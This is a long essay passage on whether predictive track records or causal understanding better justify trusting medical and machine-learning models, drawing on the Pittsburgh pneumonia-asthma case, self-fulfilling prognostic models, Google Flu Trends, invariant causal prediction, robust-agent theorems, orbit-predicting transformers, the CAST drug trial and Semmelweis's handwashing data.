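In the 1990s a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods of building a model for this purpose. They had records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, and used 9,847 to build the models and the other 4,352 to test them. The models used facts such as age, breathing rate and a history of asthma to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

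The models did well. About 11% of the test patients died, but among the roughly 30% each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used the same records to produce readable rules that sorted patients into low and high risk. They set the program to count a death in the low-risk group as a much worse error than a survivor in the high-risk group. When they weighted such a death 30 times as heavily, the rules put 1,521 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died. This was about the 1% death rate that the project's doctors wanted, although the rules classified only 45% of all patients correctly. The most accurate rules classified 90% correctly but were useless for this purpose because they put nearly everybody in the low-risk group.

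One rule from the project was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) attributes this real pattern in the data to the intensive care that asthmatic patients usually received.

This explanation came from the doctors' own causal reasoning. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about the rule at a project meeting, and the doctors said it was probably a real pattern and that most of these patients had probably gone straight into hospital. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The two explanations have slightly different implications, because an asthmatic patient who goes home loses the benefit of intensive care but might keep some of the benefit of having come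 early.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how an accurate prediction can be a bad guide to whom to send home.

| Patients with pneumonia | Die with usual care | Would die at home |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 5 | 20 |
| 100 without asthma | 10 | 12 |

A model that gives the first group a 5% risk and the second a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated. Yet 15 more patients die if the hospital sends home the first group, which has the lower predicted risk, compared with 2 more if it sends home the second. The model estimates asthma patients' risk of death under the care that hospitals used to give, P(death | asthma), but the decision depends on their risk if the hospital sends them home, P(death | do(send home), asthma).

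Neither more records of the same kind nor external validation at any other hospital that sends asthmatic patients to intensive care would reveal the mistake, because both would confirm the 5%. Ambrosino and colleagues were aware of the general problem. All their patients had been in hospital, so they had to assume that patients with a very low death rate there would do no worse at home. They planned to check this with data that included patients treated at home.

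The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a weight. On the dataset with 14,199 patients, the lead was only about 0.02. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they had found the problem only because another program had learned it as a readable rule. Caruana and colleagues point out that if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might have rated them as low risk too, and nobody would have known to check for that error.

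Logistic regression had the same fault, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that graphs the effect of each fact. It reached an AUC of 0.857 on the larger dataset, slightly above the other methods they tried there. It again gave asthma a protective effect, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with the last two conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before removing the terms.

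A readable model therefore helps only someone who knows enough about the disease to see which graphs look wrong. Removing the asthma term does not give the right answer either, because the model then ignores asthma, which the doctors thought made pneumonia much more dangerous. The records contain no patients treated at home, so a better estimate would have to come from another source. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a later study on which Cooper also worked, predicted a broader outcome that included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. This at least avoids counting a patient saved by intensive care as one who was never in danger.

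### Accurate predictions that cause harm

If hospitals had begun sending asthmatic patients home because of the asthma model, more of them would have died, and the model's predictions would have become false. Someone who kept checking its accuracy might eventually have noticed. In other cases, harmful decisions based on a model make it look more accurate.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts from the tumour's growth rate whether a patient will survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these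 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. While everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. If the hospital then follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die and the AUC rises to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

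The reverse can also happen. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls. Withdrawing the model because its AUC fell would be a mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, good performance on past data gives no information about whether acting on a model will help, even if the data come from another hospital.

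They prove a similar result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it has changed treatment only for patients for whom the treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% now do, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. The hospital would still have to work out whether the cause was the model or something else that happened at the same time.

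These results come from proofs and simulations, so they do not measure how often hospitals make such mistakes. The proofs also assume that doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact about each patient. Still, the radiotherapy example is plausible, and hospitals sometimes withhold demanding treatments from patients with a poor predicted outcome.

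*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the problem could continue over time. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse this treatment to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts patients with a stem-cell transplant in this group, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. Since the hospital no longer tries ECMO on these patients, it will not find out if the treatment improves enough to save them.

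A prediction can make the evidence of its accuracy unreliable even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such predictions "operative" self-fulfilling prophecies, because they change only how the outcome comes about. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life support. The patient dies, and the prediction counts as correct whether or not she would have lived with treatment. A long record of such successes would be a poor reason to believe the model's next prediction.

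*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction may have influenced, and looking at cases where doctors did not see the prediction or treated the patient anyway. This would help, but doctors who treat a patient despite a prediction of a poor outcome may have noticed a hopeful sign that the data do not include.

### Testing the decision

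Someone who trusts records can accept all of this and reply that people have been keeping the wrong record. To decide whom to send home, researchers should test the policy of sending people home. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some doctors or other care-givers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. If more patients die when doctors use the model, researchers can conclude that it is harmful without knowing why. Cooper and colleagues had also wanted the pneumonia models to be carefully validated, preferably in randomized trials.

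This reply shows that a mechanism is not strictly necessary for finding such errors. The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening tested a way of using software in this sense. But a trial has to be large enough, and the researchers have to compare the right patients. Suppose that 1,000 pneumonia patients have doctors who use the model and 1,000 have doctors who don't, and that 50 in each group have asthma. With the death rates in the table above, sending the asthmatic patients home would cause seven or eight extra deaths. If about 110 patients in each group would have died anyway, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. A separate comparison of the asthmatic patients would show about ten deaths with the model and two or three without it, but the researchers would first have to think of making that comparison. They could compare dozens of subgroups, but then some would differ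 by chance.

Patients would also have to die from the error for the trial to reveal it. The doctors in Pittsburgh recognized the danger at a meeting, using what they already knew about asthma. Even if causal knowledge is unnecessary in principle, it can help researchers discover that a policy is dangerous with much less harm, and it can tell them which patients to watch in a trial. But doctors can be just as confident about mechanisms that turn out to be wrong.

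### Google Flu Trends and records that expire

A source with an excellent record can also stop being reliable. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already measured the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but its figures came with a delay, so Google built its system to predict them sooner. According to *The Parable of Google Flu* by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), *Nature* reported in February 2013 that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

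Lazer and colleagues blame "big data hubris", which is the assumption that a very large dataset can replace traditional data collection. They also blame "algorithm dynamics", meaning changes in the search service and in how people use it. These two causes support different conclusions about mechanisms, so it matters which was more important.

If the system relied partly on searches that become common in winter, someone who knew about flu could have spotted the weakness in advance, because flu does not make people interested in winter sports. If Google changed its website in a way that prompted more people to search for flu, knowledge of the disease would not have helped. Someone would have needed to understand how the data came about: a person catches flu, feels ill and types certain words into Google, which counts the search. The estimate could go wrong at each step. For example, healthy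 people might search for flu because they had read about it in the news.

Such possibilities are easy to list after the failure. Before it, a careful person might have listed twenty without knowing which would happen, when, or how large the error would be. People can use a causal account to decide what to watch, but it may not show them when a record of accurate predictions will stop being a reliable guide.

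The failure could also be corrected with little causal knowledge. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with the CDC's older figures, and regularly recalibrating them, worked substantially better than using either source alone. In their view, Google Flu Trends "could have largely healed itself" this way. If the estimates have been twice the CDC's figures for several weeks, it makes sense to halve the next one, whatever the cause. In a later reply, they stressed that not all big data projects have these problems.

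This remedy works when the right answer is known soon, mistakes in the meantime do little harm, and the change lasts long enough to correct for. Flu estimates meet these conditions fairly well, but breast screening does not, because a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Monitoring is also unreliable when people act on the predictions, as with the radiotherapy model, whose AUC improved while patients died. In such cases, people may not discover that the model's track record no longer applies until it is too late, and a correct causal account could help them notice earlier.

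## The view that performance under changed conditions is what counts

On the third view, a causal account and a predictive record both matter as evidence of invariance, meaning what will stay the same when conditions change. A record provides this evidence if it covers varied conditions, and a causal account provides it if it gives a reason to expect the same result in new ones. A radiologist's experience, like a classifier's record, is a guide to a new case only if whatever made it reliable still holds.

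### Relations that survive intervention

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this idea. Roughly, X causes Y if intervening on X could change Y, or the probability of Y, without affecting Y by any other route. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain, because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

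Woodward treats invariance as a matter of degree. A spring stretches twice as far under twice the weight. This holds for many weights but fails once a weight is heavy enough to deform the spring. Woodward would still call the relation causal, since it holds under a range of interventions. A causal claim therefore doesn't have to be a universal law, but anyone who relies on it needs some idea of where it fails.

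A relation can also survive one kind of change and not another. Barometers predict storms in Oslo and Madrid, in summer and winter, but the relation breaks if somebody tampers with the needle. A person who only wants to know whether to take an umbrella can still rely on the barometer. Similarly, a doctor who wants a diagnosis needs the relation between a classifier's score and pneumonia to hold for the patients at her hospital. If she wants to know whom to send home, she needs a relation that will survive her own intervention. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low risk lacked such a relation.

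### Finding what stays the same in two hospitals

In 2016 the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned invariance into a method for finding causes, called invariant causal prediction. It needs data from several "environments", such as different hospitals. The researcher tries every combination S of the available predictors and keeps those for which

P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment,

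apart from differences that could be due to chance. Here Y is the outcome and X_S stands for the values of the predictors in S. The method then reports only the predictors that appear in every surviving combination. If the environments differ in ways that do not act directly on the outcome, the full set of the outcome's direct causes should survive. Anything common to all the survivors must then be one of those causes.

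Suppose two hospitals each have records of 1,000 patients with a cough. The records show whether a patient has trouble swallowing, which can cause pneumonia because food and saliva get into the lungs. They also show whether a doctor ordered a test of the patient's phlegm. The order is a consequence of pneumonia, since doctors tend to order the test for patients who seem to have it. At hospital A, they order it for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. At hospital B, they order it for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of the others. Trouble swallowing affects 200 patients at A and 500 at B. With these invented numbers, the shares of patients who have pneumonia are:

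| Patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 20% |
| Trouble swallowing | 30% | 30% |
| No trouble swallowing | 10% | 10% |
| Test ordered | 59% | 27% |
| No test ordered | 2% | 6% |
| Trouble swallowing and test ordered | 79% | 39% |

There are four combinations to try: no predictors, trouble swallowing, the test order, and both. Only trouble swallowing on its own has the same relation to pneumonia at both hospitals, so the method reports it as a cause. This result requires no knowledge of lungs, but it does require assuming that the hospitals do not differ in some other way that affects pneumonia directly. A flu outbreak near hospital B would probably change the 30% and 10% there, and then no combination would have the same relation to pneumonia at both hospitals. The method also needs the hospitals to differ in some way, because if they were exactly alike, every combination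 would have the same relation at both, including the one with no predictors, and the method would report no causes.

Relying on the invariant predictor has a price. Suppose developers use hospital A's records to build one model from trouble swallowing alone and another from both predictors. They then try both models at B and at a hospital C, which has the same patients as B but different habits. Doctors at C treat obvious pneumonia at once and keep the test for doubtful cases, so they order it for 10% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of the others. The models' AUCs are:

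| Model | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble swallowing only | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Both predictors | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The model with both predictors does far better than the invariant model at A and still ranks patients better at B, even though one of its relations has changed. Its probabilities at B are badly wrong, however. It gives patients with both features a 79% risk of pneumonia, but only 39% of them have it. At C it does worse than chance. Whether to prefer the invariant model depends on how likely the next hospital is to resemble C, which cannot be determined from either table.

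*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two ways of using a causal diagram to choose predictors for a clinical model. One keeps only the causes of the outcome, so in this example it would keep only trouble swallowing. The other keeps the "Markov blanket", the set of variables that together hold all the information the diagram's variables provide about the outcome. That set can include consequences of the outcome, so it would contain both predictors.

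Allowing only causes as evidence would be strange in diagnosis, since it would exclude the chest X-ray, where white patches are a consequence of pneumonia. The probability of pneumonia given a white patch, P(Y|X), changes when the disease becomes more or less common, but how pneumonia looks on a film, P(X|Y), should stay roughly the same because fluid blocks X-rays at every hospital. There is no similar reason to expect doctors everywhere to order the same tests, since a manager could quickly change that policy. Causal knowledge here helps to distinguish the consequences of a disease that are likely to be stable from those that are not.

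### Robust to what?

In 2023 the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote argued that robustness is always the robustness of something to something. A precise claim about robustness has to specify what should stay stable, how much it may deviate, what else may change, and by how much. For example, "The classifier's AUC falls by no more than 0.05 when the hospital switches to any of these four scanners" is precise enough to test, unlike "The classifier is robust."

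A source can be robust in some respects but not others. In the example, the swallowing model's AUC is robust to changes in how doctors order tests, but the other model's isn't. A classifier's AUC may also be robust when there are fewer cancer cases, even though a much smaller share of its alarms are then correct. The same applies to experts. A radiologist might stay accurate when using a new scanner but become less accurate at the end of a night shift.

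The third view is more demanding than it may first appear, because it requires specifying which conditions change. The comparison between the radiologist and the classifier may come out differently for older patients, portable machines and a new strain of flu.

### Whether robust prediction requires a causal model

A system that performs well under enough different changes might need causal information, even if its builders didn't mean to include any. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They use "agent" for anything that chooses a decision based on its inputs, including a classifier choosing a label. An agent's "regret" is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible agent in the same conditions.

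Informally, the theorem is that if an agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions. The model consists of a diagram of which variables affect which, and the probabilities. If the agent always does as well as possible, the model is exact. If its regret is small but not zero, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the diagram may leave out some weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

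A simplified case shows how decisions can reveal a cause. An agent has to label an unseen patient "pneumonia" or "healthy" and scores a point if the label is correct. It knows that the patient comes from an imaginary experiment. With probability q, the experimenter gave the patient pneumonia, and otherwise the experimenter only gave the patient trouble swallowing. If trouble swallowing leads to pneumonia in 30% of cases, the probability that this patient has pneumonia is

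q + (1 − q) × 0.3.

The best label changes from "healthy" to "pneumonia" when this passes 0.5, at a q of about 0.29. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.29 can solve the equation backwards to get the 30%. The observer then repeats the experiment with patients whom the experimenter has given normal swallowing. If the agent now switches at about 0.44, the implied risk is 10%. The observer can therefore infer from the agent's choices that trouble swallowing raises the risk of pneumonia by 20 percentage points. If pneumonia caused trouble swallowing instead of the other way round, a good agent would switch at the same q in both experiments.

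The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must do well under every "local intervention" on the variables that affect its score, including ones it cannot observe, and under random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention fixes a variable or transforms its value regardless of the other variables, for example by curing everybody's asthma. The best decision must depend on conditions in the environment. The agent's decisions must not affect those conditions, so the theorem covers diagnosing patients but not treating them. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, which leaves out some finely balanced ones. For example, a variable that changes an outcome's spread but not its average may make no difference to the best decision, so nobody could detect it from the agent's choices.

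The agent may also know which change has taken place. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that this is unnatural because a real agent has to find out about changes through its own senses. Richens and Everitt answer this kind of objection in their paper by arguing that an agent that can cope without being told could also cope if it were told, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how any agent would manage the harder task.

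Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cured certain diseases and caused side effects. She cannot experiment on the patients to learn what has changed, but she should still be able to judge who is at risk. To do this well across many such changes, she must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need similar information.

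None of this shows that any particular classifier has a causal model. A classifier that has worked at five hospitals has passed a tiny part of the test. A classifier that always gives the same image the same label couldn't pass all of it, because the best label for an ambiguous film depends on how common pneumonia is. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal some causal knowledge, but less. They also point out that training on many tasks cannot produce a causal model if the training data contain too little information to identify one.

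The theorem is also about an agent's behaviour, not its internal workings. The Alignment Forum post compares it to theorems that derive a person's preferences from the bets they would accept. An observer can describe consistent bets as maximizing a quantity, but this doesn't show that the person calculates it. Similarly, reconstructing a causal diagram from an agent's decisions doesn't show that the agent consults one. The post therefore calls "world model" a misleading term for the result.

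Later papers relax some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can pursue a sufficiently varied set of goals over several steps must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) obtains a similar result for agents that do well on average but not necessarily in the worst case. Knowing the effect of each action still isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died after one treatment would have survived with another.

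These results partly support both sides of the original disagreement. People who want a mechanism are right that a sufficiently robust agent must have causal information. But an agent could have that information without being able to explain it, and a very good record under very varied conditions would be evidence that its decisions reflect real causes. In practice, the records people have cover a much narrower range of conditions.

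### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. His description was extremely accurate, but he couldn't explain why the planets moved this way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravitation that also apply to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned such laws.

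Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions from the earlier ones. On solar systems that were not in its training data, the transformer's predictions accounted for almost all the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999).

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a different task. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is

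F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a small amount of new data. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on forces from thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

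The network also failed a more general test. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which each answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, and fine-tuned the network on each. It often gave similar answers for physically very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones. The researchers conclude that it behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

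They found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained several networks to predict legal moves, and each network's top choice was legal about 90% of the time. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Richens and Everitt cite an earlier Othello experiment in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a network, altered it, and saw the predicted moves change to match. Both results can be true because a network can use information about the board to choose moves without having enough of it for a different task.

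Someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next week has little reason to care about the nonsensical forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every simulated planet followed an ellipse. A network could therefore predict the positions without any law of force, much as Kepler did. The experiment shows that an excellent predictive record on one task is weak evidence of how well a network will do on a related one, but not that the network's orbits would have been wrong.

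*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Training only partly corrected this. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the trained network's internal representation of the bins with an R² of only 0.86, and a network without accurate positions cannot work out distances or forces.

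They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, because small errors otherwise built up until a predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Finally, they varied the context length, which is how many past positions the network can use. Over short intervals, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from the current one and the one before, so two should be enough. The researchers then checked how accurately they could read the forces, or the shape of the ellipse, from the network's internal activity:

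| Past positions available | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Error in predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better predictions, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose the network with the better predictive record would therefore choose the one that represents the forces less precisely.

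Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind of model could cope with conditions very unlike its training data. They did not test this, and whether it holds probably depends on how the conditions change. If a collision knocks a planet onto a new ellipse, the Newtonian network has all the positions it needs after two observations and should predict the new orbit, while 98 of the Keplerian network's 100 positions still come from the old one. If the star instead becomes twice as heavy, the Newtonian network would presumably go on applying the old force, because all the stars in this experiment had the same mass, and its predictions might then be wrong.

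It is also unclear whether the Newtonian network uses the forces that researchers can read from it. Vafa and colleagues warn that many quantities may be readable from the same network, and that reading them cannot show which ones it uses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to know what to look for, which would be a serious problem in a field where the law is still unknown. Part of the dispute is over the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for everything from video generators to learned simulators. A network could represent forces internally and still fail to apply them to a new task.

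### Equal scores, different behaviour

The orbit experiments compared networks with different designs, but even models with the same design, training data and test score can behave differently when conditions change. In 2022 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this "underspecification", because the data and the test do not determine which of many possible models the developers will get. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their performance differed more when conditions changed. For example, models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina varied in their accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

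This could happen with pneumonia. If doctors at a hospital order a phlegm test for exactly the patients who have a white patch on their X-ray, a model that detects the patch and a model that uses the test order will have identical AUCs there. Even a million more patients from this hospital would not reveal a difference between the models, but a few hundred from a hospital that uses different criteria for ordering the test might.

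A retrained classifier can match the old version on every test its developers have run and still fail somewhere the old one worked. Developers can look for such differences by changing the conditions, but this requires suitable data. In the review by Phuntsho and colleagues, only 97 of the 322 formally published studies that compared ways of adapting large medical-imaging models (about 30%) included an externally validated result that met the review's criteria.

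### Training models to be invariant

Developers could also try to build invariance in from the start. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a family of methods that look for predictors that make small errors in the training environments and keep some statistical relation the same across them. Developers hope the stable relation reflects a causal mechanism the environments share.

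The results have often been disappointing. In 2021 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a comparison that tested many such methods on images from settings not seen in training. They found that carefully implemented ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on all the data, did about as well as the special methods. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern for most methods on Wilds, another collection of difficult shifts. The paper's own method, which draws on causal relations, did better than ordinary training on almost all the datasets. This is some reason for optimism, although researchers are less likely to be neutral when they test their own method.

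Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly have a causal influence on the outcome, then compared models that used only these features with models that used all the available features. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate, both in the original setting and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new setting as the models with all the features. Special causal training methods did no better than ordinary training on the causal features.

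This is strong evidence against a rule that developers should discard every feature that isn't a cause. It fits the two-hospital example, in which the model with both predictors still ranked patients better at hospital B. The datasets may also have lacked many important causes, and non-causal features can substitute for them. But the shifts Nastl and Hardt studied were differences between existing groups of people, and perhaps few of these resemble hospital C, where a useful relation reversed. Someone who cares about average performance in fairly similar places should probably use all the features, but the need to avoid a disaster in an unusual place gives more reason to worry about how each feature came to predict the outcome.

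Looking for invariance may be more useful for discovering causes than for improving predictions. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) compares two versions of a method that learns short combinations of yes-or-no rules. One version looks for relations that hold in two environments. With models of up to ten rules, this invariant version found more known causes than the ordinary one on four of six real datasets and the same number on another. This modestly supports the idea behind invariant causal prediction, but finding more causes does not by itself improve predictions.

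These failures count more against the methods than against the third view. Nastl and Hardt judged the models by how they performed in new settings, as this view recommends, and the models with no causal restrictions did best. If a causal method cannot outperform an ordinary one under the changes people actually face, its causal motivation is not enough reason to trust its predictions more.

### Changes nobody has tested

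There will always be changes that no test has covered. Suppose a classifier works well at ten hospitals chosen at random from a large group. At the usual 95% level of confidence, it could still fail at up to about 26% of the hospitals in the group, since a classifier with that failure rate would succeed at all ten about 5% of the time. Two hundred successes in a row would reduce the figure to about 1.5%. But neither figure applies to a hospital outside the group, or to one that buys a new kind of scanner next year.

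No predictor can be guaranteed to work under arbitrary changes, so *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* calculates how badly a predictor could perform in an unseen setting, given assumptions about which causal mechanisms differ there. A hospital could use such a bound to decide whether the worst case is acceptable. But the bound is only as good as the assumptions, which must come from knowledge of how the settings work. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty when conditions go beyond past records.

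Causal knowledge also helps people choose which changes to test, as it did with the portable X-ray machine. However, a radiologist may not think to test a difference that affects the classifier's output but not her own reading, such as a marker in the corner of the film. Testing at a varied set of hospitals could reveal such a problem even if nobody had anticipated it.

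## How reliable expert causal reasoning has been

A radiologist's explanation is a reason to believe her conclusion only if explanations of that kind tend to lead to true conclusions. London thinks they often don't in medicine, and cites failed treatments as evidence. Some of those failures were disastrous, but we can't tell from a few famous cases how often experts go wrong.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

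Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that come too early. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that survivors with many early beats were more likely to die suddenly. They also had a plausible explanation: in a damaged heart, an early beat can set off a fast, chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood. Encainide and flecainide suppress early beats by making heart cells harder to excite, so the drugs should have prevented many of these deaths. Their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them by April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

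The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing early beats saved lives. The investigators recruited people with a heart attack in the past two years, at least six early beats an hour and few or no noticeable symptoms. In an initial test, one of three drugs suppressed the early beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. The first step of the causal chain, that a drug would suppress early beats, had therefore already held for everyone in the main trial.

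After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on a placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch also reports, the deaths were:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
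| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The investigators could not say why the drugs had killed people. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, discuss one possibility. An electrical impulse normally dies out because the tissue it has just passed through needs time to recover. If it travels in a loop, for example around a scar, it may return after the tissue has recovered and go round again. This can happen only if the loop is longer than the impulse's "wavelength":

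wavelength = speed of the impulse × recovery time

If the impulse travels at 50 cm per second and the tissue recovers in 0.25 seconds, the wavelength is 12.5 cm, which is too long for the impulse to keep circling in a 10 cm loop. A drug that slows the impulse to 30 cm per second shortens the wavelength to 7.5 cm, so the impulse can keep circling. Encainide and flecainide slow the impulse, so they may have removed most of the early beats but made the remaining ones more dangerous.

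The same formula suggests that a drug that lengthens the recovery time should protect patients. Researchers tested one such drug, d-sotalol, in similar patients and stopped that trial early too, because 5.0% of patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1% on the placebo. A longer recovery time can trigger a different dangerous rhythm, although Lane and Tinker think the evidence that this caused the extra deaths is open to challenge.

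Howick repeats an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. This seems too high for encainide and flecainide in the United States. If all 200,000 users had faced the extra risk seen in the trial, nearly 10,000 more people would have died in ten months, compared with about 47,000 American combat deaths in the war. The extra risk may also have been lower for the many users who, unlike the trial's patients, had never had a heart attack. Even a fraction of 10,000 deaths is still a terrible result for a treatment with such a good explanation of why it should work.

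The argument for the drugs tested in CAST relied on a record as well as a mechanism, since early beats did predict death. CAST therefore does not simply show that a record is more reliable than a mechanism. The beats may have been a sign of the danger rather than its cause, and it took an experiment to reveal the mistake, because more data on which patients died would not have done so. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with many other heart conditions that it did not study.

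### Semmelweis and the doctors who doubted him

In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis was an assistant physician at the General Hospital in Vienna, where many women died of childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth. The hospital had one maternity clinic staffed by doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, and another staffed by midwives. In March 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died after a student cut him with a scalpel during an autopsy. The colleague's body showed the same damage as the bodies of the women. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and in May he had them start washing their hands in a chlorine solution.

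Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the death rates in the doctors' clinic from his published figures:

| Period | Women | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April and May 1847 (washing began in mid-May) | 606 | 93 | 15.3% |
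| June 1847 to February 1849 (washing) | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

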